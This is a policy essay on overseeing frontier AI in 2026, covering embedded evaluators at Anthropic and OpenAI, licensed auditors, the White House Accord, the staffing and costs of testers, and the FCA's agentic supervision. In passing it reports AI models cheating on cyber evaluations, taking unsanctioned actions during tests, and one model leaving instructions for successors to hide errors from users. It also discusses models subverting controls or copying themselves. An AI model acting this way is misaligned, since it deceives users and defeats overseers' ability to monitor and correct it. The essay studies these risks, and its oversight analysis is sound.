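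SAFA would keep much of Hassabis's design but drop the federal supervisor, which is a large part of why FINRA works. The law requires stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, so they can't escape its rules by resigning, but a developer that disliked a SAFA rule could leave. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that voluntary standards would complement compulsory federal safeguards, not replace them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026).

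SAFA also wouldn't cover the whole industry. 李 reports that the organisers don't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although their models could come under the standards later if they reach the threshold. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. The summer's hacks count against this position because they harmed organisations that had no contract with the developer. It would be reasonable if a faulty model harmed only the company's customers.

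### Embedded evaluators

A test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, points out that a misaligned model could do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by running unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on things nobody can learn from the finished model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how its staff react to a warning.

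In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. The company already published reports of hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) welcomed this admission as support for her view that a long report isn't necessarily a complete one.

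He also wanted the evaluators because he was calling for developers to slow down. If five companies promise to slow their research, each will suspect the others of cheating, and outside evaluators working inside each company could check whether it was keeping its promise. Altman soon replied that OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

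#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

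METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are a change from METR's 11-week study, in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The first full assessment under the new terms should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

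Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it tries to share such details when they matter enough. For similar reasons, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. A good review from the lowest tier might therefore be one of several, with the others unpublished, so it matters which tier an outside reviewer belonged to.

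#### Apollo at OpenAI

OpenAI began with shorter and narrower agreements, which it signed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls that developers place on them. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

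Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect it in a model's written reasoning. It will get relevant code and datasets, records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If a checkpoint from week six hides its mistakes and one from week four doesn't, Apollo can look at what the training rewarded in between, which no test of the finished model could reveal.

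OpenAI keeps considerable control, however. The access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI must authorise them. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, but Apollo would find this hard to verify because it can't inspect material it didn't receive.

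Under similar terms for publication, Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence it includes. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* says there will be two reports. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers can then discount a reassuring conclusion if OpenAI refused to provide the data behind it, though they won't know what the data would have shown. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that these limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding on whether models can act against users.

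Transluce, a research group that investigates AI behaviour, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. This is a sensible use of a short pilot, because a flaw in OpenAI's tests affects every model the company uses them on.

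Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a later and weaker promise, without mentioning Altman's. The pilots could still lead to something more permanent.

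#### What bank examiners have that METR lacks

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators rely on these examiners to notice dangerous bets before they threaten the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't remove the examiner, while METR's main power is to publish its findings.

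US bank supervision also has an early-warning system that AI oversight could borrow. Since 1991 the law has sorted banks into categories by how much capital they hold to absorb losses. When a bank's capital falls below a set level, the regulator must act, and the bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. At the lowest level, the regulator normally has to take over the bank within 90 days. Because Congress set these responses in advance, a reluctant official has less room to delay.

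For AI, the warning sign might be the share of a company's research that its models lead, with a fixed response at each level. At 50%, for instance, the company might need evaluators to approve its monitoring before it trained another model. Amodei (2026) moves in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

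Such a system can be no better than the number that triggers it. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, even though its supervisors had 31 unresolved complaints about how it was run. The research share would be an even less reliable trigger, because Anthropic's figure of 26% came from Claude's own grading. A company near the limit would also have a reason to change how it counts tasks. Embedded evaluators could help by recalculating the number from the company's internal records.

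### Licensed auditors and the White House Accord

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models for three years at a time. This design needs neither a national body nor a permanent team in each company. Each applicant for a licence would have to submit a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified acceptably low.

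Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use a certificate as a defence if somebody sued over an injury or property damage that the certified model caused. The auditor would have to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements, and would report every year to the attorney general and the legislature. The attorney general could revoke the licence of an auditor whose plan had become inadequate.

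This would reward caution without requiring officials to write technical standards. But the reward would matter only as much as developers fear lawsuits, and it would come at the expense of injured people. If an auditor wrongly certified the model that writes attacks on software, a hospital that lost its records in such an attack might find it much harder to recover damages from the developer.

As introduced in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, would require anyone who carries out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first and pay a fee. The agency would publish information about the auditors and accept complaints about their conduct. That would help a customer or journalist find out who was responsible for an audit, but enrolment alone wouldn't prove that an auditor was competent.

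The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with the transparency bills that Anthropic backed in California and New York. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. Even so, he regards his five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

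- The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the whole system.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Large companies in other industries use much the same structure. But the Accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, puts no agency in charge, names no auditors and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that the commitments go little further than what the companies were already doing, though the document leaves open turning them into law.

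| | Hassabis's body | Embedded evaluators | SB 813, as introduced | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Anthropic wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially | Presumably the developers who want certificates | Left open |
| Who appoints the examiners | Left open, but the board would have an independent majority | The developer | The attorney general licenses them and the developer picks one | The developer |
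| What they may see | The model, up to 30 days before release | METR: about what Anthropic's own risk staff see. Apollo: agreed material on agreed models | Depends on the auditor's plan | Left open |
| What they may publish | Left open | METR: its findings, with narrow cuts. Apollo: its conclusions, with evidence that OpenAI can limit | A yearly report to the state | Left open; reports go to the board committee |
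| Who can stop a release | The body, once its test is compulsory | The developer | The developer; an auditor can only withdraw a certificate | The developer |

### Capture and lenient auditors

Regulatory capture happens when a body that should protect the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. Industry funding is an obvious cause, but it doesn't always lead to capture. If every developer must pay a levy set by law, a company can't punish the body for an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money. SAFA would lack this protection because no law would require developers to fund it.

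Personal ties may be harder to avoid, because so few people understand frontier models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because of such ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. METR's conduct suggests more independence than these ties imply, since it publicly told Anthropic that the company's February argument about catastrophic risk was inadequate. But a critic can fairly reply that the public shouldn't have to rely on METR's character.

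The field is small, and SAFA's early list of possible leaders includes people who already have roles in other AI organisations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is listed as a possible scientific adviser. SAFA would set the qualifications for auditors, so she could be advising on standards that her own organisation has to meet. The list also names Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 notes that the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

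The industry could also capture the rules by making them too expensive for newcomers. *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece on the Accord, argues that the six companies described controls they already had, so a later law based on the Accord would cost them nothing and burden everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made a similar accusation about the companies' safety campaign. Hassabis would address this by exempting all models below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board.

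That answer protects small companies but not an open-source developer that reaches the frontier. Anyone who downloads a model file can remove its safeguards, so nearly every powerful open model might fail a strict test. Hassabis would probably accept this. He told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities that no government could control. An open-source developer and a safety researcher can therefore disagree about whether the same test is regulatory capture or a necessary safety measure.

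A developer that picks its own examiner can choose a lenient one. The Accord gives developers the most freedom to do this, because it sets no qualifications for examiners. SB 813 would limit the choice to licensed auditors, but an auditor that refused certificates too often might lose customers to more lenient rivals. The attorney general could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but might not notice the problem until a certified model had done harm. Hassabis's plan would leave developers no choice of examiner, because a single body would do the testing, but if its tests missed a danger, no rival would be likely to catch it.

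SAFA's auditor qualifications and AB 1405's public register could help by excluding the worst candidates. An agency could also assign auditors to developers, as courts assign judges to cases.

### Withdrawal of access and political misuse

A company can end voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Apollo's authority at OpenAI expires after four months. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may also soften a conclusion without being asked. The right to complain in public gives some protection, since removing METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, but a company in a close race might accept the embarrassment.

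Amodei replies that governments should make embedded evaluators compulsory, and that companies should start now because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Legislators can also use voluntary schemes as working examples, and learn from Apollo's experience which kinds of access a law would have to guarantee.

Even guaranteed access is of limited use if examiners can't keep up with the developer's work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people will spend most of their time reading what a frontier developer produces. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the places they have time to check, and the client then feels reassured about the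 places they didn't check.

Giving the power to a government avoids the problem of withdrawal but creates a risk of political misuse. After the Trump administration blocked Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis took this as an argument for his plan. With fixed thresholds and a published deadline, a company could show that it had passed the test, and a government that blocked its model anyway would have to explain why.

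A hostile president could still attack such a body through the agency that supervised it, because after *Slaughter* he could probably dismiss the agency's leaders. Amodei's agency would be a more tempting target, because it could block releases from the first day. Private evaluators are less exposed but not immune. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, in its investigation of the summer's incidents. That may be ordinary fact-finding, but it would probably burden METR more, because a small nonprofit has far fewer lawyers than the companies it examines.

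### Coordinating a slowdown

Hassabis's last step, a coordinated slowdown, could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to make their products worse or improve them more slowly, however good their reasons. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of making such an agreement. Amodei expected this problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety.

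Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests this clause could be the most important part of the document if it works as the exemption Amodei wanted. It is far from certain that it will, because the Accord has no legal force and a court may not treat the president's signature on a voluntary document as permission to limit competition.

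A slowdown would also need a different kind of inspector from those in Hassabis's plan. His body would receive models up to 30 days before release, so it could tell whether a company had slowed its releases, but not whether it had slowed its training. A company could release models more slowly, as promised, while using a much stronger model internally to build the next one. Embedded evaluators could see that training run as it happened, but under the present agreements they couldn't stop it.

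## The staff, money, computing power and access an overseer needs

All the bodies described so far would need technical staff, computing power, a budget, access to models and internal records, and legal powers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has specialists, money and computing power, but can't make a developer hand over a model. The EU's AI Office can demand a model but has far fewer specialists to examine it.

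### Technical staff

Without technical staff, an overseer can run a test but can't tell whether the score means anything. On one benchmark of airline customer service, an AI agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI testing. Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Staff therefore need to check the records to see whether a model solved a task or found a way round it.

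Staff also have to prevent tests from doing damage. In late July, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, though UK AISI found no resulting harm. It has since tightened the security of its tests, which requires engineers as well as testers.

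UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to leave, perhaps for a company whose models they have tested.

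The AI Office employs about 145 people, but most of them work outside its AI safety unit. The European Commission lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "societal good". Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By late July it had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

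A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units have 71 people between them and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would make 111. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

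Hiring staff will be slow. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the EU's hiring difficulties largely to its rigid pay scales, which can't compete with private-sector AI salaries. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser the year after applications closed, though it has since appointed one.

A small staff also has to neglect some risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. About 36 people work on the most advanced models, so moving some of them to other risks would leave fewer for those two.

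### Computing power

An overseer without enough computing power may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. AI agents read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of them. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compared a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task with one of 50 million. At the lower limit, the most advanced models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. At the higher limit, they had the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. One simulated attack on a network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

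The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the attack it has written. On a health benchmark, every model reached its best score within the usual limit.

A single attempt at a cyber task is still cheap. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are run many times. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once each for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times would cost about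 $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

Testers need to repeat each task because agents are unreliable. On another customer-service test, success can fall from 60% to 25% if testers count only the tasks that an agent completes in all eight attempts. If a model could write attacks on software, even one success in eight might be dangerous, and testers who ran the task only once would probably miss it.

Testing costs have risen quickly since late 2025. Before then, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its score, so testers had little reason to pay for them. The UK's AI Security Institute went from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, and then to more than 100 million for the latest models. Some tests now need hundreds of millions, according to the institute's *Optimal stopping*. In one test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, a model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software.

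Testers can save some of this money. On benchmarks of simple questions, they can often cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best published reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. UK AISI's method stops testing once further attempts would barely change the estimate. On public benchmarks of maths, science questions and writing, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs, but the saving on long cyberattacks could be much smaller.

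UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This access probably helps more with research and with testing models that anyone can download than with testing Claude or GPT, which normally run on computers their developers control.

### What a year of testing would cost

An overseer with too little money has to leave some models untested or keep using old tests. The UK's AI Security Institute receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected budget too small for the enforcement it will have to do.

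Staff time costs far more than computing. METR's study of Anthropic took four people 11 weeks and covered only one subject. An overseer would have to study several dangers in every important model.

A hypothetical body tests 12 models a year. For each model, it spends 40 person-weeks on each of four subjects: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the strength of the model's safeguards. If each tester can test for 40 weeks a year, the body needs 48 testers. Another 48 people build new tests and the secure environments they run in, and 24 manage the body, handle legal questions and protect confidential material.

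Employing these 120 people costs $30 million a year. Outside specialists, such as virologists who provide a human score for comparison, cost $6 million. Premises and equipment cost $5 million, and computing costs $1.2 million. The total is $42.2 million. The table shows how the total changes if one assumption doubles and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Yearly total if it doubles |
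|---|---|---|
| Cost of employing one person | $250,000 | $72.2 million |
| Models tested | 12 | $61.4 million |
| Person-weeks of testing per model | 160 | $54.2 million |
| Staff who build tests and secure places to run them | 48 | $54.2 million |
| Managers, lawyers and security staff | 24 | $48.2 million |
| Outside specialists per model | $500,000 | $48.2 million |
| Premises and equipment | $5 million | $47.2 million |
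| Attempts per model | 10,000 (1,000 tasks, ten times each) | $43.4 million |
| Computing cost per attempt | $10 | $43.4 million |

The $10 is UK AISI's average for cyber tasks. The other values are illustrative, though a salary near UK AISI's limit, plus a pension and an office, could plausibly cost about $250,000.

The total depends most on the cost of employing people. If the body had to spend $1 million per person to compete with AI companies, which is still less than some of UK AISI's staff gave up, it would need $132 million a year. The budget is therefore realistic only if more than a hundred capable people will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere.

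The cost of computing could grow much more than twofold, so it may matter more than it appears to in the table. If the limit rose from 50 million tokens to a billion and the cost rose in proportion, each attempt would cost $200 and the whole budget would reach $65 million. UK AISI has already tested one twentyfold increase. A second would probably cost less than this estimate, because only the longest tasks need so many tokens and the price of a token may fall.

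At the starting values, each additional model costs $1.6 million, of which only $100,000 is for computing. CAISI's $10 million a year would cover less than a quarter of the total cost. UK AISI's budget is about twice the total cost, partly because the institute also funds research and grants.

### What money can't buy

An overseer without access to a model before release can discover its dangers only after the public has started using it. The kind of access matters too. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that would comply with harmful requests, as developers have often done for CAISI. OpenAI also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitor that guarded the models. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led OpenAI to improve its safeguards.

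Without internal records, testers may find that a model behaves badly but not learn why. UK AISI says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". However, The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general but withhold the details of particular models.

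Testers also get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that companies and testers had published. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 about two months later. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. The longest recent period on the list was the three weeks METR spent testing GPT-5.

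Those three weeks seem to be near the maximum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer used nine outside testing groups and gave none of them more than three weeks of continuous access before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it.

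More money can't make up for a short testing period. Extra computing power lets testers run many attempts at once, but it doesn't help much with a single long attempt, in which each step depends on the last. It also doesn't give staff time to design an experiment for a behaviour they notice on the second day.

Developers can also refuse access. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times said it was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained the decision.

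UK officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". The government replied that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so Anthropic's refusal to share its own model may be an exception. But UK AISI's funding, staff and reputation didn't get it access to Anthropic's model. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defends voluntary testing but hasn't ruled out a law.

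The AI Office can already require companies to provide documents and access. It can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Mondaq says a formal request must set a deadline and warn the company of possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. UK AISI, by contrast, can't penalize a developer that misleads it.

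The EU hasn't yet used these powers to do the kind of testing that UK AISI does with developers' consent. The AI Office first used them to ask for information. ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, relied on an offer from Anthropic and began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Even if the AI Office demands access to a model, it will need people who know how to test it, and a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily attract them under its present pay rules.

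### The Institute for Progress's recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to prepare ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations. It wasn't sure that automation was already making AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP therefore looked for policies that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. It proposed that every policy should meet five criteria:

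1. It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

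Three of the recommendations concern the government's own capacity. The first is to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for that sum and regards this as the minimum. The $84 million is about twice the illustrative budget above, but the centre would also advise other agencies, help shape export controls and pay for safety research.

IFP thinks independence matters more than size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a cabinet member or senior White House official, place its own staff inside frontier developers, and organise a network of outside evaluators. The centre could also pay developers for specific safety work, for instance by subsidising computing for their alignment teams.

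The second recommendation is to divide the work clearly between agencies. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, relying on the testing centre for expertise. The centre's findings would help the public health agency manage biological risks, the security agencies manage cyberattacks, and the Treasury manage risks to the financial system. This would cost little, and it might have given the testers more say when the government blocked Mythos and Fable in June.

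The third is for intelligence agencies to collect more information about Chinese AI development and protect American developers from espionage. Chinese companies are unlikely to let in American examiners, and American law can't easily force them to, so spying may be the main way to learn what they are building.

More money for testing easily meets the third criterion. A government that can measure how well models write cyberattacks will benefit whether or not AI automates AI research. The payments to developers are harder to reconcile with the fifth criterion. The centre would fund companies it also examines, and it might hesitate to report that safety work it paid for had failed. A direct line to the White House would carry the same risk of political influence as the informal reporting that CAISSI's staff already do.

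Placing staff inside companies would still depend on the companies' consent unless Congress made it compulsory. IFP does want Congress to require some disclosure, and points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that only their own staff use. It would also require regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such models.

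Congress would also have to provide the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act proposes $20 million a year, less than a quarter of IFP's minimum.

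## AI tools for regulators and for the firms they regulate

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists could use AI to get more done with the ones it has. The firms it supervises could use AI to do the work that rules require, which might make strict rules cheaper to follow. These two uses affect each other, because much of what a regulator reads comes from the firms.

### The Mills Review's supervisory model

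The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks, insurers and investment firms treat their customers, has one of the more detailed plans for AI-assisted supervision. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change personal finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) made seven recommendations in July. The sixth was an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do much of the gathering and checking that supervisors do now.

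At present a firm works out what the rules require, collects evidence that it complies and submits a report. A supervisor reads the report, asks follow-up questions and decides whether to take further action. Under the new model, firms would send structured data about results for their customers as events happen, instead of at fixed intervals. The FCA would combine complaints, prices, advertisements, financial-market trades and orders, and information about which AI models and data suppliers firms share.

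AI agents would sort the submissions, compare the evidence with what the FCA expects, draft requests for anything missing and keep a log of unresolved problems. They would also look for patterns across firms. In Mills's example, many firms use an AI model that starts to behave differently after an update. Each firm might notice only a change too small to act on.

The FCA could detect a change in a shared model that a single firm would probably miss. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model, and each turns down 100 of its 500 monthly applicants. After an update, each turns down 110. A single lender would probably ignore the ten extra refusals, because chance alone typically shifts its monthly figure by about nine. Across all 50 lenders, refusals would rise from 5,000 to 5,500, while chance would typically shift the total by only about 63. The FCA would know within a month that something had changed,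 though not whether the new refusals were mistakes.

The more the agents may do alone, the less reaches a supervisor. Mills describes five roles that AI can leave to people. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. When AI is a consultant, it recommends and a person decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer only watches while it acts. Mills wants the FCA to go as far as the approver role but no further. In the lending example, an agent could draft a request for all 50 lenders' refusal records, and a supervisor would decide whether to send it. People would also make every decision to intervene against a firm or punish it.

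The agents would still have more power than this limit suggests. Mills would automate some routine, low-risk processes and expects the FCA's agents to sometimes communicate directly with firms' agents. An agent that passes unusual cases to a supervisor also determines which cases she never sees, as Anthropic's monitor does when it ranks transcripts for review.

Continuous supervision matters more once firms use AI agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that oversight after the event becomes a poor way to manage risk when a firm's AI both makes decisions and carries them out. The firm may not be able to explain those decisions, because an AI system's account of its own reasoning can be plausible and wrong. The firm may also not know about faults that the model's developer has found but not passed on. A supervisory agent that read only the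 firm's reports would miss whatever the firm didn't know. Mills therefore has good reason to concentrate on results for customers, since a rise in refusals is visible even when nobody can explain it.

### What could go wrong, and what the FCA has decided

Large firms could probably supply data in the right form quite soon, but Mills expects smaller ones to need simpler systems or more time. Agents that exchange messages also need verified identities, limits on what they may do, auditable records and rules for when to call in a person. Mills leaves open whether agents can communicate widely unless all the data is machine-readable, and suggests the FCA may have to proceed case by case.

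The FCA would also have to decide which anomalies to pursue. It handles about 1 billion rows of data a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). If its agents wrongly flagged one row in 10 million, supervisors would get 100 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more real abuse through. Mills worries that firms may avoid new products and reasonable risks if the FCA questions every small irregularity. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, suggests that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace. Agents could add to the strain at first by finding more problems than people have time to investigate.

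When the FCA published the Review in July, its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed it without committing to particular recommendations. Jessica Rusu, who runs the FCA's data and intelligence work, went further in October, setting out a plan in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026) to make the FCA an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* describes this as automating more supervisory work and intervening sooner.

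The FCA is putting six of the seven recommendations into practice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). For the seventh, a free public AI service for financial guidance, it will build on existing work instead. It is developing a "first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. It is also building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms whose anti-money-laundering controls become its responsibility in 2028. AI is attractive here because giving each of these firms just one day of a supervisor's time a year would take about 270 people.

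In August the FCA launched an interface that lets firms' software read its rulebook directly, and it is working on similar interfaces for collecting data. It also plans to use generative AI to review the documents that firms send it. Other British regulators are adopting similar tools. The competition authority has a tool that scans bids for public contracts for signs of collusion, and it plans to develop agents that detect harm to consumers.

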